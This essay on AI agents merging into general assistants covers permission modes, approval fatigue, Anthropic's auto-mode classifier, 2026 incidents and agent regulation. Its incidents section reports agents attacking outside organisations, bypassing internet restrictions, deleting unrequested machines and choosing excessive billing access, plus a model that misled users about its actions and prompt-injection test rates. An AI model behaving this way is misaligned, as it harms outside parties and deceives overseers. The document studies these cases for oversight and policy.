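- By default, ChatGPT can read and edit files in its workspace, and asks the user for anything further.
- With auto-review, software reviews the requests for further access. OpenAI warns that it can make mistakes.
- With full access, ChatGPT can edit any file on the computer and run commands over the network without approval.

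Employers can set limits too. OpenAI lets administrators turn capabilities on or off by role, and a separate Lockdown Mode can block a capability that a role would otherwise allow. An employer therefore no longer needs a separate product to give an agent to only some staff.

### Approval fatigue

Having an agent ask before every action seems safest only if people read the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

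Claude Code originally asked for the user's approval before every command and file change. In August 2026 Anthropic replaced this default with "auto mode", in which a classifier reviews each tool call and blocks those it labels risky. When a call is blocked, Claude looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

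The merged Claude assistant asked before acting by default, but for many users that default lasted only about six weeks. In a 22 October update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

Anthropic's main argument is that manual approval was not working. Users approved 97 per cent of permission requests in Claude Code, which is weak evidence on its own because careful reviewers would do the same if nearly all the requests were safe. The stronger evidence is that many users were already bypassing the requests. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules to let certain commands through, many of the rules broad enough to allow almost anything, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with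 the checks switched off.

The best evidence comes from an experiment. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for what they understood to be a coding study. At one point in each session, the text of a single permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about approvals. Anthropic then ran its classifier on the same commands. Its published totals imply these results:

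| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, compared with 89 per cent for the classifier. Requiring both to approve would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier alone. The testers also got worse as a session went on, blocking about 17 per cent early on and about 5 per cent after fifty or more requests.

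Those testers worked in an environment built for the study and had none of their own files at risk, so they probably took less care than they normally would. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it reports that business customers using auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code submissions. Still, the artificial conditions alone don't easily explain the decline within sessions, because they stayed the same throughout.

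Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and may have done riskier work in one than the other.

People do pay attention to some approval requests. They rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3 per cent of individual actions. Plans come up less often, and judging one requires knowing what the user wants, which a classifier can only guess. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a user may reject a plan that is dull or incomplete but not dangerous. Still, the gap is some evidence for keeping a person involved where preferences matter and leaving routine checks to software.

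A rough calculation shows why this is attractive. If one request in a thousand is dangerous and a person catches 13.6 per cent of those, the person would have to answer about 7,350 requests for each danger caught. OpenAI similarly advises programmers who use its automatic review to start by redrawing the boundary of what the agent may do freely if too many mundane actions need checking. For purchases, which are rare and costly, its payment feature for dots instead requires the user to review and approve each one. People are less likely to approve purchases by reflex because they buy things much less often than an agent reads a file.

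How well automatic review works depends on both the classifier and the model it supervises. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 scenarios, ten times each, in which outside material such as a web page contained hidden instructions for the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the attack in 19.03 per cent of attempts with full access and 5.83 per cent with Codex's automatic review, so the permission level made a large difference for that model. The newest Claude models carried out the attack in an average of only 0.09 per cent of attempts with no checks and in none with auto mode, so most of their resistance came from the models themselves. Trajectory Labs didn't test the safeguards in either company's own browser extension, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

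Approval also depends on whether a system reports its own actions accurately. In late September OpenAI shelved a more powerful version of Astra because, according to Business Standard, it had shown a high willingness to mislead users about its actions. Someone who approves such a model's summary may approve an action that never happened or miss one that did. A reviewer, human or automatic, therefore needs to see the actual tool call.

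### The incidents of 2026

Several AI systems acted against outside organisations in 2026. Most of the well-known cases happened in tests or training, not in products customers were using.

| Case | Where it arose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | test of hacking ability | OpenAI agents attacked a real company |
| Anthropic's disclosure, 30 July | misconfigured tests, from April onwards | Claude models breached three real organisations |
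| Australian government health website | internal testing | OpenAI agents broke into the site |
| Outside chatbot, 20 September | training | an OpenAI agent reached a service it should not have been able to use |
| Virtual machines, before July | everyday work by OpenAI's staff | GPT-5.6 Sol deleted machines that nobody had told it to delete |
| Blocked actions at Anthropic | everyday work by Anthropic's staff | auto mode stopped Claude before it did damage |

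METR investigated an attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack, though nobody had asked them to. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

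The breaches during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The developers intended the tests as exercises, but a set-up mistake exposed real organisations to the models. Business Standard reports that the Hugging Face attack and the break-in at the Australian health website both happened during OpenAI's internal testing.

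These cases are a poor guide to how often an assistant would do the same. A test of hacking ability gives the model a hacking task and a score to pursue, sometimes with its usual safeguards switched off, while the cyclist gives it no such task or score. The cases do show that the models had the necessary skills, and that telling a model what is in scope does not reliably keep it within those limits. If a company gives an assistant the same model and tools, it relies on the model's training and the harness to prevent the behaviour.

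Individual approval would have been almost useless at Hugging Face, because one person would need more than 190 hours to read 70,000 messages at ten seconds each. Only technical limits on what the agents could reach, or software monitoring all the agents at once, could have worked at that speed.

The cases from everyday work are closer to what a customer might experience. Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode blocked while its own staff were using Claude. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public site instead. In another, it was about to stop processes in roughly two thousand groups of running programs and delete training jobs that were using hundreds of chips. In the third, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full control of the account.

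None of these cases required an attack. In the first, Claude could not use the permitted method and tried another, as GPT-5.6 Sol had done when it could not find the virtual machines it was supposed to delete. An assistant with access to email and a calendar could easily make the same kind of mistake. If it could not edit the meeting, for example, it might write to the cyclist's friend. Anthropic chose these examples to promote auto mode, so they don't show how often the classifier fails, but they are more typical of delegated work than a break-in is.

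### OpenAI's pause on tools

In late September, OpenAI drew the line at tool use when it paused some of its own work. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) quotes the company as pausing all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model.

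Press accounts differ on why OpenAI paused training. Press Trust of India links the pause to the training incident of 20 September, while the Associated Press links it to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

Under this definition, a model could still answer from its own knowledge but could not look up a weather forecast. The pause therefore drew the line at the first tool call, where hardly anyone would draw it in ordinary life. That makes sense for a company unsure whether its containment works, because even a read-only search tool connects the model to the outside world, and the agent in the September training run had misused that kind of connection.

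The pause also applied only to the most capable models, and it probably left out models that customers were already using. On 29 September, a few days after announcing the pause, OpenAI launched dots, which use tools all day and run on GPT-6 Astra. So the company treated tool use as too dangerous in one setting while selling more of it in another. The two decisions may be consistent if dots had safeguards that the internal work lacked, but OpenAI did not explain the difference when it described the pause.

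### Models and systems in European law

The European Union's 2024 AI Act distinguishes general-purpose AI models from AI systems. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks and fit into many kinds of products. A model becomes part of a system when a developer adds other components, such as a user interface. ChatGPT and Codex are therefore systems, and GPT-5.6 Sol is a model.

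The Act defines an AI system as one that operates "with varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. This definition covers both the cyclist's forecast and the rescheduled meeting. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission interprets "autonomy" as some reasonable degree of independence from human involvement, which excludes only systems that depend entirely on manual operation. A system must therefore have some autonomy to count as an AI system at all, and the Act has no separate category for agents.

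The Act's heaviest duties for models apply to those with "systemic risk", which it presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their developers must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk based on other criteria, including its autonomy and access to tools. Agentic behaviour can therefore increase a developer's duties, even though the duties apply to the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a similar structure, with risk tiers for loss of control, hacking, harmful manipulation and weapons of mass destruction, and a section on model reporting.

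In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission treats a model as the same model whatever its developer does to it after the large initial training run. OpenAI's chat-tuned version of GPT-5.6 Sol and the version in Work and Codex would count as one model if both came from the same run. European law would then not separate the agent from the assistant, even though OpenAI's release schedule lists them as two versions.

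Under the EU AI Act, the heaviest duties for AI systems depend on intended use. Software that screens job applicants or judges creditworthiness is high-risk, whether it gives advice or acts. Such a system must keep automatic logs, and a person must be able to override or stop it. The Act also addresses approval fatigue by requiring that overseers be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. A general assistant can become high-risk without any technical change if a company repurposes it to filter job applications, and the developer's legal duties can then pass to that company.

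Most of these high-risk rules are not yet in force. An amending law delayed them until December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Once in force, they will still leave out some agent tasks that directly affect other people, such as moving a friend's appointment or ordinary shopping, because these aren't on the list of high-risk uses.

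### Rules written for agents

Singapore has gone further towards treating agents as a separate subject. In January 2026, its government released the voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* at Davos. The framework advises organisations to assess and limit risks before deployment, keep people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls and help users act responsibly. Much of the advice is about controlling what agents do, for example by limiting which tools they can use and requiring approval for irreversible or high-stakes steps.

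Even this framework has no exact definition of an agent, and *Towards Agentic AI Governance* quotes its statement that there is no consensus on one. The framework instead lists common features: some independent planning and action over several steps towards a user's goal. Its examples of actions include searching the web, so an ordinary assistant that runs a few searches before answering would arguably qualify. That would matter more in a binding law than in voluntary advice.

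The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose a narrower boundary. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure AI agents. It was interested in systems whose actions make lasting changes outside the system itself, and it mostly set aside chatbots that do not act autonomously. That boundary includes rescheduling the meeting but not giving the forecast. In February the Center began a wider initiative on agent standards, including security and identity, and another part of NIST asked how organisations should identify agents and authorise their actions.

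NIST's standards are usually voluntary, but contracts and later laws can refer to them. A company that wants its agent to log into other firms' systems also has a commercial reason to use a common identification method. Such a method could let websites keep recognising agents even after users stop thinking of them as separate products.

### Rules about conversation

Some governments regulate the relationship an assistant forms with its user. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and covers systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. They must also tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user to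 take a break at least every three hours.

The California law exempts bots used only for customer service, productivity and certain other purposes. The word "only" makes the exemption hard to apply to a merged assistant, because someone may use ChatGPT for spreadsheets and also talk to it about a divorce. A dot is marketed as a worker, but it has a name, a cartoon face and a memory that carries over between conversations, so it may be closer to the law's definition than the marketing suggests.

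China's rules on human-like AI interaction services came into force on 15 July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 covered products that imitate human personality and ways of communicating while interacting with users emotionally. It proposed reminding users after two hours of continuous use and having a human take over when a user spoke of suicide. These limits concern conversation, so they would apply even to a product that could not take actions such as sending email.

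The South China Morning Post reported in July that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable humanlike custom "agents" before the rules on conversation took effect. The companies use the word for characters that users design and talk to, so a law that defined agents by their commercial name could easily cover the wrong products.

To see how these rules overlap, suppose three separate products each do one thing for the cyclist.

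| Rule | Answers a question about rain | Reschedules meetings | Offers company every night |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties on general-purpose models | apply through the model | apply through the model | apply through the model |
| Singapore's framework for agents | borderline | applies | probably not |
| NIST's work on agent security | mostly outside | covered | mostly outside |
| California's companion law | no | no | applies |
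| China's rules on human-like interaction | no | no | apply |

If a company merges the three into one assistant, every row may apply to the same product, which would need both the break reminders and the limits on actions. Lawmakers would then have to specify whether a duty covers the whole product or only the conversations and actions that trigger it. A cyclist who asks about rain doesn't need a warning about emotional dependence, but the company may find it simpler to show the warning to everyone.

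### Should agents be a legal category?

The case for a legal category starts with liability. When an agent harms an outsider such as the cyclist's friend, the user, the company that deployed the agent and the developer of its model may all share responsibility. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) analyzes AI agents using agency law (the law on people who act for others) and economic theory about delegation. He argues that familiar remedies such as monitoring and incentives may fail when an agent very quickly makes decisions that people cannot interpret. Anat Lior suggested in 2020 that the law could treat AI somewhat like an employee, whose employer is liable for harm done in the course of the work.

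A second argument is for identifying agents and recording what they do. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Without an identifier, a shop that receives a strange order cannot tell whether to contact the customer, the company behind the agent, or both. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) argues that accountability has to cover the whole system, because methods for explaining a single model's output do not capture how an early mistake spreads through later steps. This supports logging, since an investigator needs the sequence of tool calls as well as the final message.

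Opponents can first argue that companies could evade the law. If it used the AI Agent Index's threshold of three tool calls, a company could make its system stop after two and begin a new run. If it relied on marketing, a company could call the product an assistant. Brinnae Bent argued in 2025 that the term "agent" had been diluted beyond usefulness, and *Towards Agentic AI Governance* repeats her warning that a bad definition may mislead policymakers. Courts can often disregard a change of name, but only if the law gives them some other feature to look for.

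The moving border is a harder problem because it can shift without anyone acting in bad faith. Anthropic changed the default in most Claude apps from asking to acting six weeks after merging its products. OpenAI's catalogue grew from over 4,000 apps in September to more than 10,000 plugins in December, or roughly 90 new ones a day if the two counts are comparable. If the law treated an assistant as an agent once it could change something outside the conversation, an assistant might become an agent because another company released a plugin.

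A law can avoid both problems by regulating the action, and there are precedents. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, recognises an "electronic agent", a program that initiates an action or responds to a message without human review. Such programs can form binding contracts even if no human was aware of the terms. The definition doesn't depend on intelligence or product type, so it would cover both a simple ordering script from 1999 and a dot that orders groceries under a standing instruction.

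Liability law may not need a separate category for agents either. A California law that took effect in January 2026 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It applies equally to bad advice and bad actions. The law doesn't settle how to divide responsibility among several companies, and a special regime for agents might help with that part of Kolt's problem.

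Action rules also have weaknesses. An agent that can both read private files and send messages can leak those files, yet action rules tend to treat reading as harmless. Business Standard reports that OpenAI said in September its agents had leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users. An action rule also works only if something enforces it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were already outside their authorised scope, so another rule against attacking companies would not have stopped them. They were not contained, and because containment is the responsibility of whoever trains and tests the model, duties on models are better suited to requiring it than action rules are.

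Together, model rules and action rules can therefore serve most of the purposes of a legal category of agents, without anyone having to decide which products belong in it. The main exception is identifying agents. The cyclist's friend, who opens a calendar and finds the meeting moved, can't tell whether a person or a program moved it. The AI Act requires disclosure when an AI system interacts directly with someone, but it is doubtful whether an altered calendar entry counts as interaction. A law could require a label on any message or change that software makes without a person's review. Websites would need more than a label, because they have to decide whether to admit a program before it does anything. They would need a reliable way to recognise an agent when it arrives.

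## Earlier mergers of AI categories, and how forecasts about agents turned out

Between 2024 and 2026, AI companies launched reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, beside their chat models and later tried to merge the two, much as they have with agents. Reasoning models are the closest precedent for agents because they also started with different training, higher costs and their own entry in a menu. Other attempts to cover two uses with one model stalled or were reversed. Since early 2025, several people and organisations have published forecasts about agents for specific dates, some of which have now passed.

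### How reasoning became a setting

When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, it presented the model as the start of a new series and reset the numbering to one. OpenAI (2024) reported that its reasoning model scored 83 per cent on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematics Olympiad, while GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, scored 13 per cent. But o1-preview could not browse the web or accept uploaded files, and outside developers could not yet have it call their own tools. OpenAI expected GPT-4o to remain better for many common uses in the near term. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2024) also saw major trade-offs in cost and performance rather than a simple successor to GPT-4o.

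OpenAI planned at the time to continue both series. It dropped that plan five months later and then merged the two series in two steps.

| Date | Arrangement in ChatGPT | Months since o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | a separate reasoning model, which users pick from a menu | 0 |
| 7 August 2025 | one name, GPT-5, with a router that chooses between two models | 11 |
| 6 August 2026 | one model for instant replies and deeper reasoning, for Plus and Pro subscribers | 23 |

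A router is a program that reads each request and decides which set of weights will answer it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) lists what its router considered: the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit instructions such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on evidence such as when users switched models by hand and whether answers were correct. If r(q) is the router's choice for a request *q*, the answer comes from

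π_fast(answer | q) if r(q) = fast

π_slow(answer | q) if r(q) = slow

With adjustable effort there is only one set of weights, θ, and the setting *e* controls how long the model reasons before it answers:

π_θ(answer | q, e)

Qwen3, a family of models that the Chinese company Alibaba released in April 2025, is a public example of how to train such a model. According to notes by newfacade, the Qwen team fine-tuned one model on a mix of examples with and without written-out reasoning. The model could then also answer from unfinished reasoning, which made settings between full reasoning and none possible. When the reasoning reaches a length the user has chosen, the software cuts it off and inserts a sentence to tell the model that time is limited.

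If a router misclassifies a hard question, the question goes to a model that may not be able to answer it, and the tone may change when the next question goes to the other model. A single model on too low a setting has the same knowledge and style but spends too little time on the question. The router is cheaper to run, however, because its fast model can be a smaller network. That may help explain why OpenAI took another year to deliver the single model it had planned.

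A router also leaves the developer with two models to test. OpenAI named GPT-5's fast and reasoning models separately in its system card. OpenAI treated the reasoning model as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which brought stronger safeguards. So that year, reasoning was part of the same product as chat, but the reasoning model was still a separate model and was tested separately. Once one model covers every setting, its developer has to plan for what the model can do at the highest setting.

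This precedent suggests that general-purpose assistants will absorb agents, but the comparison is imperfect. More reasoning changes only how long an answer takes and what it costs, whereas a more agentic assistant might move the cyclist's meeting by mistake. OpenAI could therefore make reasoning an adjustable setting without deciding what actions the system is allowed to take.

The single model of August 2026 also served only Chat, not Work or Codex. If agents had kept to the same timetable as reasoning, the process that began with Operator in January 2025 would end around the end of 2026. In late November, OpenAI was still giving Chat its own version of GPT-6.2 Sol.

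### Qwen3 goes the other way

Alibaba split reasoning and chat into separate models just before OpenAI put them behind one router. According to Qwen's documentation, users could switch a single model in the April version of Qwen3 between a thinking mode for maths, logic and code and a non-thinking mode for general chat. About three months later, in July, the team replaced the largest Qwen3 model with two, an "instruct" model that answers directly and a "thinking" model that reasons first.

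Nebius (2025), a cloud company that offers the Qwen models, quotes the Qwen team's explanation. After talking with its community, the team "decided to stop using hybrid thinking mode" and said it would train thinking and non-thinking models separately to "get the best quality possible". Willison (2025), in *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, called the split a reversal when Qwen also applied it to a smaller model.

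The evidence that separation itself improved quality is weak. The new instruct model did much better than its predecessor on Qwen's own benchmarks, but Willison had seen no independent results when it came out. The team had also had three more months to improve its data and training, which could account for much of the gain. In Willison's informal test, which asks for code that draws a pelican on a bicycle, the smaller of the new thinking models drew a worse picture than its non-thinking counterpart, though one drawing is little evidence.

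Spillover between modes is a plausible mechanism, though. With thinking switched off, the small hybrid model Qwen3-8B still included fragments of reasoning such as "wait" and "hmm" in its answers. Similar spillover could make a model trained for long tasks act too readily in a chat, and training two versions is a crude way to avoid that.

Qwen also had less to lose from a split than OpenAI did. It publishes its weights, so many of its users are developers who can download whichever version suits them, whereas most people who open ChatGPT presumably don't want to choose. The split was between tuned versions of the model. The two large models have the same size and design as the hybrid, and quite possibly the same original training.

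### Voice keeps its own model

Voice has long been part of ChatGPT as a product, and people can use it by pressing a button in the ordinary app. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes three designs for the underlying system. The first used one model to transcribe speech, a language model to write a reply and another model to read it aloud. It was slow, and information could get lost between the models. The second, Advanced Voice Mode, handled audio in a single model, but it relied on silence to tell when the user had finished, so it sometimes interrupted people who had paused to think.

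That single model also became outdated. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing GPT‑Live* that ChatGPT's voice mode used a model from the GPT-4o era until July 2026, long after typed chat had switched to newer models.

The replacement, GPT-Live-1, can listen and speak at the same time. Many times a second, it decides whether to talk, wait, interrupt or call a tool. When a question needs a web search or long reasoning, it sends the work to another model (GPT-5.5 at launch) and keeps the conversation going until the result comes back. OpenAI kept this division of work when it offered the voice model to outside developers in September, according to its *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026).

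Voice has therefore been absorbed as a product, but it still runs on separate models. OpenAI also tests these models separately, and its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers them on their own. They seem to be separate because of timing, since a model that thinks for a minute before each reply can't say "mhmm" at the right moment.

This suggests an outcome for agents between a full merger and two separate products, in which one model talks to the user while another does the work, much as dots pass tasks to Codex. But GPT-Live doesn't cleanly separate chat from agents, because the model it delegates to also answers typed questions in ChatGPT.

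OpenAI also extended its existing split between products to voice. Its *ChatGPT Business* (2026) release notes describe two separate voice experiences from July, one in Chat for questions and brainstorming, and one in Work and Codex for starting tasks and coordinating several agents.

### The return of GPT-4o

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o and four other models for people signed in to ChatGPT. According to the Spanish news site Que.es, users refused to give up GPT-4o, and OpenAI backed down and didn't permanently retire it until February 2026, six months later. The article is brief and badly wrong about the age of the Atlas browser, so it is a weak source for details.

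A likely cause is that OpenAI had made GPT-5 less effusively agreeable than GPT-4o, as its launch announcement explained. On prompts designed to draw out flattery, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5 per cent to under 6 per cent, and OpenAI acknowledged that such reductions can lower user satisfaction. If so, people were defending the way GPT-4o talked to them, which the more capable GPT-5 had lost.

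The dispute over GPT-4o was about the model itself, so it bears more directly on whether a company can serve everyone with one tuned version than the July 2026 protest over the ChatGPT desktop app, which was about where chat appeared on the screen. A merged model could handle long tasks better than its predecessor and still drive away people who liked talking to the old one. In the GPT-4o case, though, users' objections only delayed the change.

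### How small the sample is

GPT-4o's return concerned the replacement of one chat model with another, so it doesn't count as a possible merger. In each of the other three cases, one model could have covered two kinds of use, but only the case of OpenAI's reasoning models ended in a merger. If we assume at the start that every merger rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely, one merger in three cases gives an estimated rate of 40 per cent, with a 90 per cent range from about 10 to 75 per cent.

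Even that range is too narrow, because the cases are not independent draws. Two come from the same company, and all three were included because they are well known. The Qwen team could also reverse course again with any new release.

The count also depends on whether "separate" refers to products or models. Reasoning and voice were both part of ChatGPT while they still ran on their own models. OpenAI seems to find it easier to combine features in one interface than in one model, which matches how it has handled agents so far. The sample is too small to support a numerical forecast.

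### Altman's roadmap of February 2025

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published a roadmap on 12 February 2025 (reproduced in Willison, 2025). "We hate the model picker as much as you do", he wrote, promising a return to "magic unified intelligence". Fortune (2025) presented the plan as a response to products that had become too clunky.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 in weeks and GPT-5 in months | Right: February and August 2025 |
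| GPT-4.5 will be the last model without built-in reasoning | Wrong: GPT-4.1 followed in April 2025 |
| o3 will not come out as a model of its own | Wrong: it did, also in April 2025 |
| Systems will know when to think for a long time | Right in August 2025, by means of a router |
| Systems will be able to use all of OpenAI's tools | Partly right: ChatGPT used many tools, but users still had to select its agent |

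Altman wrote of "systems", so strictly speaking he was forecasting a unified product, and GPT-5 with its router fulfilled that forecast within six months. If he meant a single model, the forecast took eighteen months to come true. He expected the merger to cover tools as well as reasoning, but he was less accurate about tools, since the separately tuned GPT-5-Codex came out a month after GPT-5.

ChatGPT's menu also came back, and by June 2026 business users had six settings, from Instant to Pro Extended. They still had to choose one, though the menu was simpler because most settings described an amount of effort instead of naming a model.

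Altman runs OpenAI, so his roadmap was as much a plan as a forecast, and one would expect it to be more accurate than an outsider's guess. Even so, two of its concrete claims turned out to be wrong within about two months. When OpenAI or Anthropic says it intends to merge two products, that is decent evidence of where the products are heading, but poor evidence of the intermediate steps.

### AI 2027

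The most detailed outside forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In its section on mid-2025, titled "Stumbling Agents", companies advertise agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito and ask the user to confirm the purchase. Meanwhile, coding and research agents change those professions out of public view. In the scenario, the agents are "impressive in theory (and in cherry-picked examples), but in practice unreliable".

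The group assessed its own work in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026).

| Forecast for 2025 | The authors' verdict in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Personal-assistant agents appear but struggle to win wide use | Seems correct, with ChatGPT agent as the example |
| Coding and research agents begin to transform their professions | Fairly accurate, given Claude Code's rapid growth |
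| Coding agents take instructions through Slack or Teams | Not an especially large amount of this |
| Agents are unreliable, and the best cost hundreds of dollars a month | Broadly accurate, though coding agents may have been slightly more reliable |

The authors graded their own forecasts generously, and "begin to transform" would be hard to get wrong. Their numerical forecasts were less accurate. They estimate that overall progress was about 65 per cent as fast as they had predicted. They had expected a score of 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, but the best actual score was 74.5 per cent. The length of coding tasks that AI models can complete grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of their forecasting model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph they had published, which contained an error.

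Still, other evidence supports the verdict on personal assistants. In June 2026, very few of ChatGPT's individual users used Codex, though Codex is mainly a coding product. The detail about Slack was more early than wrong, since workspace agents, Claude Tag and dots all became available in Slack during 2026.

The scenario has a model called Agent-1 released in early 2026 and describes it as "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management". That fairly describes GPT-5.6 Sol in the case of the virtual machines. Agent-1 is also bad at simple long tasks, such as beating video games it hasn't seen before. If real models had that weakness at the start of the year, it was gone by September, when GPT-6 Astra was doing well on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games.

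AI 2027 describes a hypothetical late-2026 model, Agent-1-mini, that is ten times cheaper than Agent-1 and easier to fine-tune for different applications. The nearest match may be GPT-6.2 Sol, which is cheaper than GPT-6 Astra and which OpenAI soon tuned for Chat.

*AI 2027* never directly addresses whether agents will merge with chatbots, so it deserves only limited credit on that question. It describes one general model that learns to code, browse and hack in the same training, with agents for particular jobs sold as separate products built on that model. This matches 2025 fairly well, except for the months when OpenAI kept a version tuned for coding.

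### Gartner's 40 per cent

Gartner (2025), a consultancy, predicted in August that 40 per cent of enterprise applications would include task-specific AI agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5 per cent. It also expected nearly all enterprise applications to have an embedded assistant by the end of 2025. Both forecasts are about features of other software, such as an agent inside a payroll program, and not about whether agents will stay separate from general-purpose assistants like ChatGPT.

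The 40 per cent forecast is hard to score. The deadline is a few weeks away, and there seems to be no public count that uses Gartner's definition. The term "task-specific agent" is also so broad that an accounting package with one agent for chasing invoices would count the same as one rebuilt around agents.

Gartner itself pointed out the largest problem, which is "agentwashing", the practice of calling assistants agents. IT-Online, a South African trade site, quotes Gartner's complaint about this and its explanation that assistants "depend on human input and do not operate independently". If sellers relabel enough products, the share could reach 40 per cent without any change in the software.

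Gartner also has an interest in making decisions about agents seem urgent, because it sells advice on such decisions. The same press release warned software executives that they had three to six months to set their strategy for agents or risk falling behind. Until someone publishes a count with a clear definition, the forecast is best treated as unresolved. It is also evidence of what business customers were hearing in 2025.

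### Is chat dead?

Ars Technica's *Chat is dead* (June 2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing the largest overhaul of ChatGPT since its launch. Citing more than a dozen current and former employees, it linked the planned "superapp" to executives' belief that coding tools and agents would bring in more revenue. OpenAI was planning to go public that year. The July desktop app largely carried out this product plan.

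The headline's prediction about conversation looked wrong within two months. OpenAI soon gave Chat back its prominent place in the desktop app, and in August it announced unlimited text chats for free users, though it kept limits on their file uploads, images and other tools. Offering free chat while charging for heavier use is consistent with the executives' view of what makes money.

A month after the "chat is dead" report, Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026) described OpenAI as working towards a future in which people mainly talk to AI while, in the company's words, "reasoning and complex task execution happen seamlessly in the background". The two reports can both be right if people keep giving instructions through conversation but stop using systems that can only converse.

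Some outside writers hold a similar position. McGuinness's *The AI Agent Platform Shift*, an undated essay apparently from mid-2025, argued that AI was moving from chatbots to agents, but that "the prompt, whether by voice or text, is still the interface". McGuinness expected agents to exist both as standalone products, like Claude Code, and as features of browsers, word processors and spreadsheets. He also thought that a coding agent with the right connections could serve as a general-purpose one. Anthropic and OpenAI later did roughly that, developing Cowork and ChatGPT Work from their coding products.

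Gartner's sharp distinction between assistants and agents has held up less well, since the merged Claude and ChatGPT Work both carry out long tasks inside a general assistant. But Gartner also expects specialised agents to be built into business software, and that forecast doesn't depend on the distinction. A company may want an agent that applies its payroll rules, has no access to anything else and comes from a supplier it already has a contract with. Such agents could last for years even if ChatGPT and Claude absorb every general agent their makers launch.
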